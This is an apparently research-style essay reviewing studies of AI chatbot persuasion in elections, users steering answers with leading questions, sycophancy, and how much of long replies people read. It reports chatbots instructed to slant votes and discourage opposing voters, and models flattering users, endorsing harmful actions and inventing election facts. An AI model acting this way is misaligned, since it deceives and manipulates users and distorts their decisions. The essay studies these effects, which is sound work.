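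Suppose the undecided person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that rent controls lower rents, and the confident person thinks there is a 95 percent chance. They both read a study whose results would be three times as likely if rent controls did not lower rents as if they did. The undecided person's odds go from 1:1 to 1:3, so her belief falls by 25 points to 25 percent. The confident person's odds go from 19:1 to 19:3, so his belief falls by about 9 points to about 86 percent.

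If the study had been equally strong evidence for rent controls, her confidence would have risen by 25 points, to 75 percent, and his by only 3. So people who already agree with a claim can't move much further towards it.

The undecided person does not always move further. If the results were 19 times as likely when rent controls fail as when they work, both people would drop by 45 percentage points. With stronger evidence, the confident person would drop further because he started higher. But a single conversation about politics rarely contains evidence that strong.

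Describing a person's opinion with one number leaves out how much information lies behind it. Suppose a voter rates a candidate by averaging everything she has heard about him, with each item scored from 0 to 100. If she has heard ten things that average 30, and a chatbot tells her ten more that average 70, her rating rises by 20 points. If she has already heard 190 things that average 30, the same ten raise it by only 2 points. Her rating started at 30 in both cases, so no one could have predicted from it alone how far she would move.

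A *low-prior question* is one on which a person holds a weak opinion or none. On a simple account of persuasion, people should be easiest to persuade on these questions. People may also be most likely to ask them, since they have less reason to ask about what they already know.

### Three elections and a ballot measure

The best evidence on this comes from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes the creators of DebunkBot, ran experiments on the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs.

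In late August and early September 2024, 2,306 Americans rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Half picked the policy issue that mattered most to their vote from a list of 19, and the other half picked a personal quality, such as integrity. Everyone explained their choice in writing and then had three rounds of conversation with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. Lin and colleagues told the American participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its instructions only afterwards, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew it would try to persuade them. Presenting the AI as neutral makes the experiment resemble ordinary use, where people don't expect an assistant to take sides.

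The Canadian experiment compared Mark Carney with Pierre Poilievre, and the Polish one compared Rafał Trzaskowski with Karol Nawrocki. All participants in these two experiments discussed a policy issue. For the ballot measure, the researchers explained the proposal and sorted 501 people by their initial support. Those whose support was between 20 and 80 talked to an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against the measure. Those with stronger views talked either to an AI that took the opposite side or to a control AI.

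| Contest | Groups compared | Difference on the 0–100 scale | 95% interval | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | Opposing AIs | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | 2,306 |
| Canada | Opposing AIs | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 766 |
| Poland | Opposing AIs | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 523 |
| Psychedelics, moderate views | Opposing AIs | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 | 193 |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | AI in favour and control | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 | 99 |
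| Psychedelics, strong supporters | AI against and control | −5.6 | −8.9 to −2.3 | 209 |

The Canadian and Polish rows cover only the standard version of the chatbot. The first four rows measure the gap between people whom two AIs pushed in opposite directions, so they are not directly comparable with experiments that used a control group. If both AIs were equally persuasive, each moved people by half the gap, which is about 1.4 points for Harris and Trump, 5 for the Canadian and Polish candidates, and 11 for psychedelics. The average effect across the 707 issues in the earlier British study was 9.4 points, so the psychedelics effect looks fairly ordinary and the Harris and Trump effect stands out as small.

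Americans who talked to the AI that supported Harris were also 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than those who talked to the one that supported Trump. The equivalent differences were 8.4 points for Carney and 9.5 for Trzaskowski. About a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences, or roughly one point, remained about six weeks later.

Much of the persuasive effect seems to have come from facts. Telling the chatbot to avoid them cut the effect by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland. But the same instruction also told the AI not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking", which one reviewer called "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbot used metaphors instead, comparing Carney to a sea captain and a skilled gardener. In Poland, removing the personal tailoring made no detectable difference, and neither did removing all the specific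 advice on how to persuade.

In all three elections, the AI that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, but it was no more persuasive.

### Why did Americans move so little on Harris and Trump?

Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. They also found that people more involved in politics were persuaded less in every country they studied, which fits this explanation. That finding was exploratory, though, and politically involved people may resist persuasion for other reasons.

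The researchers offer two other possible explanations. One is America's two-party system. The other is that the American chatbot was instructed both to praise its candidate and to discourage people who preferred the other candidate from voting, which may have muddled its message.

The Polish experiment is some evidence against the two-party explanation. Polish voters choose among many candidates in the first round and between the top two in the second. When the researchers asked how people would vote if only Trzaskowski and Nawrocki remained, the effects were larger than in the first round, at 11.4 and 13.3 percentage points. So a choice between two people doesn't by itself make voters hard to persuade. But Poles facing a hypothetical runoff may feel much less loyalty to either candidate than Americans feel to their party.

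The experiments also differed in that half of the Americans discussed the candidates' personal qualities rather than policy. Among those who discussed policy, the gap between the two AIs works out at about 3.8 points, still well below the 10 points in Canada. The choice of AI model is also unlikely to explain much of the difference, because different models were about equally persuasive in Canada and Poland.

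Within the United States, the gap of 22.7 points for the psychedelics ballot measure is nearly eight times the gap for the presidential candidates, and the researchers collected both sets of data within a few months of each other. But one contest was about a policy and the other about people. The psychedelics figure also leaves out everyone who began with a rating below 20 or above 80, who had the least room to move in one direction, while many participants in the presidential experiment started at exactly 0 or 100. This exclusion accounts for some of the difference.

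People who strongly opposed legalising psychedelics moved by 14.8 points, though they should have been hard to persuade if extreme ratings meant firm opinions. Many may have given a low rating to a proposal they had barely thought about. Strong supporters moved less, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Familiarity with the candidates is still the most plausible explanation for the small effect in the United States, partly because removing facts made the chatbot so much less persuasive elsewhere. A proper test would compare well-known candidates with obscure ones while keeping the country, date and instructions the same.

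### Caring about a question and not knowing the answer

All the participants in the election experiments chose which issue or quality to discuss, but not the election or the AI's side. Choosing the topic could have made them easier or harder to persuade.

The researchers expected people to be easier to persuade on an issue they chose themselves. In the reviewers' reports and replies published with the paper, under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, a reviewer pointed out that people may have especially firm opinions on their top issue. The researchers agreed that letting people choose could have made them harder to persuade, because they may already know most of what there is to know about that issue, or because thinking about it may have made them more partisan. Nobody in the experiments discussed a randomly assigned issue, so the results can't show whether choosing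 made people easier or harder to persuade.

This question is hard to answer because people choose questions for different reasons. People asked to name their most important issue probably pick one they have strong opinions about, while people who can ask whatever they like may pick subjects they want to know more about. The experiments on conspiracy theories resemble the first case, since believers changed their views least about the theories that mattered most to them.

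An experiment can let people choose their questions and still differ from ordinary use. For example, someone who asks an AI about rent controls after reading a headline has chosen the question, but may care much more about other political issues.

### Who agreed to take part

One reviewer of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* also wrote that someone who chooses to spend several minutes with a chatbot "may be more open to new arguments", particularly on a survey platform where people expect to complete a task. The researchers acknowledged this and added that campaigns would find it especially hard to engage the other side's supporters, who had been persuaded the most.

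Another reviewer asked when people had dropped out, but the researchers couldn't say because their software saved only complete conversations. About 6 percent of those who answered the initial questions in the United States did not finish, compared with 10 percent in Canada and 11 percent in Poland. People dropped out at similar rates with the two sides' chatbots, so dropouts probably did not distort the comparison between them.

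The experiments may also understate the effect. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies data and complexity at Sapienza University in Rome, argues that they probably do, because people in daily life talk to AI repeatedly and may trust it more when it is built into familiar tools. He could be right about repeated use, but an experiment with three rounds of conversation can't show whether the effects add up or level off.

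### Local races, where a chatbot may be the only source

An obscure local election is a nearly ideal example of a question on which people have weak prior opinions. A voter may recognise none of the names on the ballot for a transit board and not know what the board does. If the local newspaper has not covered the race, a chatbot may be the only source she consults.

The chatbot may also have very little information. Jordan Haines's team at Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that encourages people to stand for office, built CampSight to monitor chatbots' answers about candidates. Haines, the organisation's chief technology officer, told Marketplace (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*) that chatbots often gave uncertain answers about local offices and described some of them as not real. This happened to a candidate for the transit board in the Denver area. He responded by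 getting profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference website, so that the site would list the race.

Making the race easier for a chatbot to find seems to have helped voters, and the opponents got profiles too. But the same methods could favour one side. Tim Chambers, co-founder of the consultancy Dewey Digital, says that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI companies use. Millions of pages discuss Donald Trump, so no campaign could do much to change how they portray him overall. If only three pages discuss a transit board candidate, and he wrote two of them, an answer drawn from those pages will probably resemble his campaign material.

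Haines says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. He builds a tool for influencing those answers, and Chambers advises campaigns for a living, so both have reasons to think such efforts work. Neither offers evidence that a better profile won any votes.

Chatbots can also get local facts wrong. Marketplace reports that during an election in Scotland, a chatbot invented a candidate and gave the wrong district for a voter's address. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about Proposition 4, a campaign finance measure in California, it described an old bond measure with the same name. Someone who follows state politics might have noticed the mistake, but a voter with no previous knowledge would have less reason to suspect one. People are therefore least able to spot mistakes on the questions where they are easiest to persuade.

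AI companies have made some of this information more reliable. OpenAI says in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that ChatGPT now gives American users information on registration, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles it with election officials. That should help people who ask how to vote, but it doesn't cover which transit board candidate would run the buses better.

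An ordinary assistant also has no instruction to favour either candidate. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that answers on political topics should be comprehensive, accurate and balanced. Balanced answers might change many people's opinions but leave the overall result much the same, because people would move in both directions. The effects Lin and colleagues measured are a better guide to what happens when an answer is slanted, whether on purpose or because one candidate wrote most of the available material.

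### Two errors in opposite directions

If researchers assign only familiar issues on which people have entrenched opinions, they may underestimate how much AI influences people on the questions they choose to ask. An experiment on Harris and Trump alone would have suggested that a chatbot moves voters by one or two points. The effect could be several times larger for a voter who knows nothing about the candidates for a local board.

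Assigning obscure issues creates the opposite problem. Participants may change their views a lot on a subject they would never have asked an AI about, so a large effect in the experiment is weak evidence of a large effect on the public.

These errors can interact. In a hypothetical city of 100,000 voters, 10,000 ask a chatbot about the presidential race and 500 ask about the transit board. If slanted answers move the first group by 1.4 points and the second by 11, the average change across the city is 0.14 points for the presidential race and only 0.055 for the transit board, even though the transit board has the larger laboratory effect.

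But many people leave obscure races blank. If only 20,000 of the city's voters vote in the transit board race, including all 500 who asked, the average change among those 20,000 is 0.275 points. That is about twice the change in the presidential race, where nearly everyone votes.

For claims about the public as a whole, the second error is probably larger. Politics of any kind makes up about half a percent of Claude conversations, and obscure political subjects can only be a fraction of that. The British average gives each issue roughly equal weight, however rarely people would ask about it. For small contests, where a few hundred curious voters can matter, the first error may be more serious. The rise in political conversations during the May primaries suggests that elections prompt people to ask, but doesn't show whether they were asking about the governor or the transit board.

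## How do users steer the answers they get?

In a persuasion experiment, researchers tell the chatbot which side to argue. An ordinary assistant usually has no such instruction, so which side its answer favors depends much more on how the user words the question.

A tenant who suspects that rent controls push rents up could ask a chatbot about it in several ways. She could ask, "What effect do rent controls have on rents?", which doesn't suggest an answer. If she asks, "Why do rent controls push rents up?", she takes her suspicion for granted. The most direct answer is a list of reasons, and the chatbot would have to go beyond her question to include evidence on the other side. Or she could write, "I've always thought rent controls push rents up. Do they?" This question is open, but she has also stated an opinion that the reply can support or contradict.

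A leading question can produce a misleading answer even if everything in the answer is true. For example, a list of reasons why rent controls fail can mislead the user by leaving out the rest of the evidence. Stating a belief can also produce a misleading answer, because it invites *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks whether films are getting longer, or whether it's just them. The chatbot will probably agree, and it would probably also agree if asked whether films are getting shorter. The paper attributes this partly to training on human feedback.

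### One-sided searches

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies on how people word their searches and how the wording affects their beliefs. In one, 768 online participants rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term for each. Between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, depending on the topic. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

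The correlation was higher, at 0.34, when 713 other people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and the correlation hardly changed when the researchers left them out. Others may not have wanted to admit it, but much of this steering is probably unintentional.

Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned participants to search Google for the health benefits of caffeine, its risks, or both, to measure the effect of the wording. Participants then rated caffeine on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant a more favourable view. The average was 5.06 for those who searched for benefits, 4.43 for both, and 3.51 for risks. In a follow-up, everyone saw the same balanced results whichever term they had received, and the difference disappeared, so it was the search results that had changed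 people's beliefs rather than the search terms themselves.

Chatbot answers had a similar effect when the researchers showed 774 people ChatGPT-3.5's answer to a one-sided query. They measured the gap in views between people who read answers to opposite queries, relative to the spread of opinion. On gas prices, the gap was about as large as with Google; on crime rates, it was nearly twice as large; and on nuclear energy, it was about a third as large. The answers included a sentence or two acknowledging the other side, but this evidently didn't offset their overall slant. For example, the answer on caffeine's benefits warned that too much could cause insomnia.

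These experiments exaggerate the effect of ordinary searching, because the researchers pushed people in opposite directions and most people's own search terms don't lean either way. In another study, half of the 751 participants used their own search terms and the other half were given a balanced one. Among those who used their own terms, each extra point of belief in caffeine's benefits before the search was associated with 0.64 extra points afterwards, compared with 0.55 among those given the balanced term. The direction of people's search terms accounted for only about 0.045 of the 0.64. People mostly kept their beliefs for other reasons. One may be that a single search about caffeine doesn't provide much evidence.

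Small differences in belief can still affect what people do. After 346 students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, they each picked a free energy drink to take home. Of those who searched for benefits, 52 percent chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36 percent of those who searched for risks.

### Why a conversation may bring out more bias

People write to chatbots differently from how they write to search engines. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research a contested topic, such as whether the government should forgive student debt, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine, and the others used a chatbot built on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All the systems drew on the same balanced set of documents, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

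The researchers calculated the share of each person's queries that favoured their existing view and subtracted the share that went against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine and 15 to 16 points with the chatbots. Queries to the chatbots were also longer and more opinionated. One participant complained to a chatbot about greedy colleges before asking whether that was the real issue.

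People using a search engine choose which results to open as well as what to ask. Participants who used the search engine clicked on an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that didn't. Chatbot users may do some of that selecting earlier, when they write the question.

The one-sided questions also had less effect than one might expect. Sharma and colleagues found no detectable difference between the systems in how far people's attitudes moved or in how one-sided their essays were. But when participants then read two new articles, one on each side, chatbot users favored the one that matched their views by 1.8 to 1.9 points on a five-point agreement scale, compared with 0.8 points for search engine users. Each chatbot group had fewer than 40 people, so this mixed result needs repeating.

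In a second experiment, the chatbot either supported or opposed the participant's view. The balance of queries in favour of that view rose to 43 points when the chatbot supported it, compared with 12 points when the chatbot opposed it. Users' questions therefore shape the answers, which then influence what users ask next. One participant wrote "Yeah, give me that information please" and asked for more arguments on their own side.

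In the essays people wrote after using the agreeing chatbot, sentences that supported the writer's original view outnumbered opposing ones by 52 percentage points. The gap was 16 points after the opposing chatbot and 35 after the neutral one. Sharma and colleagues took the neutral group from their first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to it alongside the others, so the comparison between the two biased chatbots is more trustworthy. People were also poor at noticing bias in their favour. Their ratings of bias were not detectably higher for the agreeing chatbot than for the neutral one.

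### Users can move the model

A chatbot's position can shift during a conversation even if it has been instructed to hold firm. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had participants debate GPT-4o on a topic chosen at random from a list of 50, and instructed the model to argue against whatever the participant believed. Participants had to debate for at least ten minutes and send at least five messages. Afterwards, the researchers gave the model the conversation and asked it to rate how much it agreed with the statement under debate.

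On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's rating moved by an average of 1.2 points, or 1.5 when it had personal information about the participant. In 89 of the 166 conversations, the gap between the model and the participant narrowed mainly because the model moved. On average, it moved toward the middle without crossing to the participant's side. These ratings suggest that the model's replies move closer to the user's position as the user makes more arguments, though they don't show that the model has opinions. About 40 percent of participants' emotional appeals came just before a shift in the model's stance.

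Jiang and colleagues say that people's own opinions barely moved, whereas the paid persuasion experiments found large effects. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the control group in Jiang and colleagues' experiment had also read a statement against their view, so the comparison shows only what a debate adds to a written argument. The debate added 0.12 points, or about 3 percent of the scale's range. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar effect, with a conversation with GPT-4o adding 2.9 points out of 100 to a written message. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction. With just over 80 people in each group, Jiang and colleagues' experiment was far too small to detect an effect of that size.

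The model's shift toward the user's view is the more useful result here. If a chatbot explicitly told to disagree shifts this much, an ordinary assistant with no side to defend may shift more.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy in personal advice, where a model can endorse what someone did as well as what they believe. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on everyday advice questions. The humans endorsed the asker's action 39 percent of the time. The models' rate was 48 percent higher, which apparently means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87 percent of the time. On 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

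They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where people only imagined a conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received agreement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had not.

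Comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of agreement making people surer from the effect of criticism making them less sure. The election experiments that set two opposing AIs against each other have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one that presented several perspectives without taking a side, and two of its studies added a chatbot that challenged the user. It found that an agreeable AI can also affect how people feel about talking to other humans.

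Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested political opinions in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants rated their support for gun control and their certainty before the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. The separate certainty rating matters because someone can become surer of an opinion without changing it. The researchers concluded that agreeable chatbots may create echo chambers that make attitudes more extreme and increase overconfidence. The study had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

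### Do people prefer the chatbot that agrees?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted their source more, and said they were more likely to return to it with similar questions. In the live chats, they rated their intention to return 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Rathje and colleagues also describe people preferring sycophantic AI, and PsyPost reports that people enjoyed the conversations because of the validation.

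Saying one would return to a chatbot is weaker evidence than returning to it. Some users also dislike constant agreement. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users said its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Others valued the validation, and one user's mental health reportedly improved because of it.

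If people's preference for chatbots that agree with them holds in daily life, those who are free to leave will spend more of their time with such chatbots. An experiment that assigns each person a chatbot can't detect this. A chatbot that challenges people might look very persuasive in the laboratory but lose most of its users in daily life.

### Is confirmation harmless?

Chatbots can influence users even when the users steer them towards views they already hold, but the usual measure of persuasion, average movement towards one side, can miss this. Suppose half of a group rates rent controls at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70. Everyone asks a leading question, gets a one-sided answer and moves five points further from the middle. The average is still 50, so the measure would show no effect, although the gap between the two halves has grown from 40 points to 50.

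Even a measure that tracks each person can make reinforcement look trivial. If someone is already 95 percent sure that rent controls lower rents, a favourable study that triples the odds he gives that belief raises his confidence by only about three points. But contrary evidence would then have to be three times as strong as before to bring him back to even odds.

A user would be right to update his beliefs on a fair sample of evidence, but agreement from a sycophantic chatbot is not a fair sample. If the chatbot would have agreed with him whichever side he took, its agreement is equally likely whether he is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule it should not change his mind. The harm comes from treating that agreement as an independent opinion. Cheng and colleagues found that participants frequently called the agreeing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of their experiments, agreement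 also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was more objective.

Reinforcement can also change what people do without changing which side they are on. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition. In the experiments on personal conflicts, people who already had an excuse for their behaviour could use the chatbot's approval as a reason not to apologise. In a few vulnerable people, repeated confirmation may contribute to delusions or dependence.

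So confirmation can do harm, but the evidence for its political effects is thinner than the evidence on personal conflicts. When Sharma and colleagues gave people a chatbot that supported their views, attitudes moved only 0.27 points further toward the views they already held, on a six-point scale. Attitudes didn't move with a neutral chatbot, and the difference between the two chatbots was just short of statistical significance.

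### When models disagree

Conversations that users steer don't always confirm what they think. The chatbots that Cheng and colleagues tested declined to side with the poster in about half of the Reddit cases. The researchers also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a signature. They reported that 47 percent of the replies that took an explicit position endorsed the action, but a typical model took a position on only 1,432 of the statements. Only about one in ten of all replies therefore endorsed the harmful action outright, although some users may read a neutral reply as approval.

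Costello and colleagues instructed a chatbot to argue against conspiracy theories that its users believed, and many of those users became less convinced. A model can therefore dispute a belief that a user states, but the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would do so without those instructions.

A milder instruction can also make a difference. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people write their own question about how age affects thinking. Without telling them, the researchers randomly assigned each question to a chatbot that gave the most relevant answer or one that covered several perspectives. People who got the broader answers viewed ageing more positively afterwards and found the answers just as useful and relevant. In a similar experiment on caffeine, asking people to imagine the opposite search before they started roughly halved the effect of one-sided search terms. A small study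 found no benefit from having people search a second time.

If nearly all the evidence points one way, a broader answer that gives both sides equal space will mislead people, including those who were right to begin with. A good answer to a leading question would state whether the question's premise is true and then cover each side in proportion to the evidence for it.

How often people ask one-sided questions matters as much as how models respond. In the first experiment by Sharma and colleagues, about 20 percent of queries favoured the person's existing view, 5 percent went against it, and the rest did neither. Leung and Urminsky examined 73 of the most common Google searches about caffeine and found that 26 percent were one-sided. These figures suggest that most questions allow the model to give a balanced answer, but neither figure comes from everyday conversations with an assistant, where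 people may say more about what they think. A more direct test would sample real conversations and count how often people state or assume a belief in their questions, and how often the reply disputes a false one.

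## How much of a long AI answer do people read?

People influence an AI's answer by how they word the question, and then decide how much of the answer to read. In the paid experiments, the models that made the most factual claims were the most persuasive. Claims can't persuade people who don't read them, although the length of an answer might still impress people who only skim it.

### How long a full reading takes

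In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. Most adults read between 175 and 300, according to *Does reading speed matter?*. A 300-word reply therefore takes the average reader about 76 seconds, and most people between 60 and 103 seconds. Ten such replies take the average reader nearly 13 minutes, not counting time spent typing.

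Participants in the contest with expert persuaders had enough time to read the AI's replies in full. The replies averaged 294 words, and a typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Reading six replies takes about seven and a half minutes, which leaves more than six for typing. However, the 14 minutes is a median that includes conversations with human persuaders, who replied much more slowly, so people who talked to the AI probably had less time to spare.

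Reading time in ordinary use is harder to estimate. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports on a four-week trial in which people who typed to ChatGPT spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day on it. At that rate, reading ten 300-word replies would take nearly three days. But the researchers had told participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and most were mainly aiming for that minimum, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). The average therefore reflects the instruction more than how long people would choose to spend.

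*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined the full chat histories of 36 American undergraduates and found that their sessions averaged 13.2 minutes. That is just enough time to read ten 300-word replies, but the students probably spent some of it typing or working in another window.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared publicly. The typical conversation had two turns on ChatGPT and Claude, and one on Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The replies averaged 1,115 tokens (word fragments), or very roughly 800 English words, which take more than three minutes to read. People may be more likely to share long, detailed answers than ordinary ones.

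The time between a reply and the user's next message is a poor measure of reading. On ChatGPT it averaged 26 minutes, presumably because many people went away and came back. Yan and colleagues found that the average gap grew with the length of the reply but levelled off at around 4,000 to 6,000 characters (roughly 700 to 1,000 words). People may stop reading at about that point, or the longest replies may be code and drafts that people copy without reading. Reply length explained only about 0.1% of the variation in the gaps on ChatGPT.

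### Where readers look

Few researchers have tracked how people read chatbot answers. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams and mouse movements to track 59 workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked chatbots at least three questions on each. In about half of the tasks, they saw two answers side by side, which is unusual in ordinary use.

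On average, the workers paid more attention to the early part of an answer than to the rest. When answers were longer, they spent more of their time near the beginning. But some read steadily to the end, some stopped partway and reread what they had seen, and some barely read the answer.

A commercial study of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, also found that people read selectively. Search Engine Land's *Most users only read a third of Google’s AI Overviews* reports that the median user scrolled through only 30 percent of a summary. The Decoder reports that users spent an average of 31 seconds on the summaries, long enough to read about 120 words. Scrolling measures how much of a summary appeared on the screen, not how much people read. People using a search engine may also want less detail than people asking a chatbot a question.

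Research on other kinds of text offers an analogy. *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024) defines skimming as picking out the most important information quickly and out of order, and cites eye-tracking studies that found it very common. NN/g, a website design consultancy, claims that people read only about 20 percent of the text on a web page. At that rate, people would read about 60 words of a 300-word reply. They probably read a larger share of a chatbot's reply, because it addresses the question they have just asked, while much of a web page is irrelevant to any one visitor.

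Chatbots also format their answers in ways that make skimming easier. Most of the Americans and Indians interviewed for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* said they liked short bullet points, clear headings and bold text because they could scan them. Someone who reads only the bold text might see the claim that rent controls reduce building but miss the evidence for it. Interviews can't measure how often people read this way.

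### Reading an answer without checking it

People who spend enough time on an answer may still miss what is wrong with it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave each of 180 Prolific participants three 200-word chatbot answers about everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Two of the three answers broke one of the stated requirements. For example, one recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it installed within a week.

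An average reader needs about 50 seconds for 200 words, and participants spent an average of 81 seconds on each answer before moving on to questions about it. They still accepted 39 percent of the faulty answers without asking for changes. When the researchers later explained the errors, participants said they had noticed only half of them.

In another group, the chatbot asked two clarifying questions before it answered. These participants felt better understood, but they spent only 55 seconds on each answer and accepted 52 percent of the faulty ones. This result suggests that users may scrutinize a chatbot's answers less when it first asks about their situation, though Zheng and colleagues were not studying persuasion.

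Participants opened at least one source for 46 percent of the answers without clarifying questions and 37 percent of those with them, a difference that could be due to chance. People at home seem to open sources far less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) used browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. They found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another website in those ten months.

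Many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search and may offer no sources to open, so 5.4 percent probably understates how often people open sources when they have them. But people also rarely open sources where they are always available. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on just 1 percent of visits to pages with an overview.

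Citations can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that participants in one study scanned the citations for names such as CNN and the *New York Times* as a shortcut for judging credibility.

### How experiments raise attention

Experimenters often tell participants to pay attention. Zheng and colleagues asked theirs to compare each answer with the stated requirements, and Chen, Kalla and colleagues told theirs to watch the campaign videos attentively. If a message persuades people only when they take it in, such instructions will make the measured effect larger than it would be at home.

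Timers are a weaker tool because they keep an answer on the screen without making anyone read it. Zheng and colleagues made participants wait 20 seconds before continuing, which is long enough to read about 80 words. The average reading times were 55 and 81 seconds, so the timer can't account for most of that time. It probably affected only the people in the greatest hurry.

Attention checks change who is in the sample. Suppose 90 percent of recruits read a message and shift their opinions by 10 points, while the other 10 percent click through without reading and don't shift. The average effect is 9 points if everyone is counted and 10 if the researchers first remove the people who didn't read. If only 30 percent of people at home would read the message, and they shifted by the same amount, the average effect would be 3 points.

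Excluding people who fail attention checks may not inflate the results much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr removed 109 people and kept 1,500. Even if none of those 109 would have changed their minds, including them would have reduced the average shift by only about 7 percent. Costello and colleagues' chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11 points among less attentive participants, compared with 12.3 and 16.8 points in their two main experiments. A bigger concern is that people who pass an attention check may still skim when nobody is paying them to read.

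Removing people after they have seen the message is riskier. If a long message bores some readers into failing a later check, removing them makes the group that received it more patient, on average, than the control group, which keeps its impatient members. The two groups are then no longer comparable.

Chang and colleagues described how people read and did not compare groups, but their filters cause a related problem. They set a minimum for how much of each answer a worker had to look at, and they checked the workers' written summaries for signs of low effort. They removed 24 of 83 workers, who had done 9.4 percent of the tasks. This made the data better suited to predicting which answers people liked, but it probably also made the study understate how often people barely read an answer.

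### When people need the answer

Some people may read more closely at home than participants do in an experiment. A participant on a fixed fee earns more per hour by finishing sooner, while a tenant who asks whether her landlord can raise the rent next month has a good reason to read to the end. In the study of AI Overviews, users scrutinised answers on sensitive topics more than those on low-risk topics such as coupons, according to The Decoder.

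Close reading could make people easier or harder to persuade, because someone who takes in more claims is also more likely to notice a bad one. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants left a faulty paragraph unchanged 24 percent of the time when they said they had noticed the error, and 92 percent of the time when they had not noticed it.

People probably read answers to political questions less carefully than answers to questions about a lease. A voter who misunderstands rent controls is unlikely to suffer for it personally, so she has less reason to read the last three paragraphs.

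### Can a long answer persuade someone who skims it?

People may treat length as a sign of expertise. In *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), an eye-tracking study of chatbot answers, the answers people preferred were much longer than the ones they rejected. But longer answers often contain more useful information, so this doesn't show that people preferred them for their length.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the total number of claims explained 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness between the groups in their contest with experts, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 percent. This is consistent with a long list of claims impressing people regardless of its content, but also with people reading every claim and believing the false ones.

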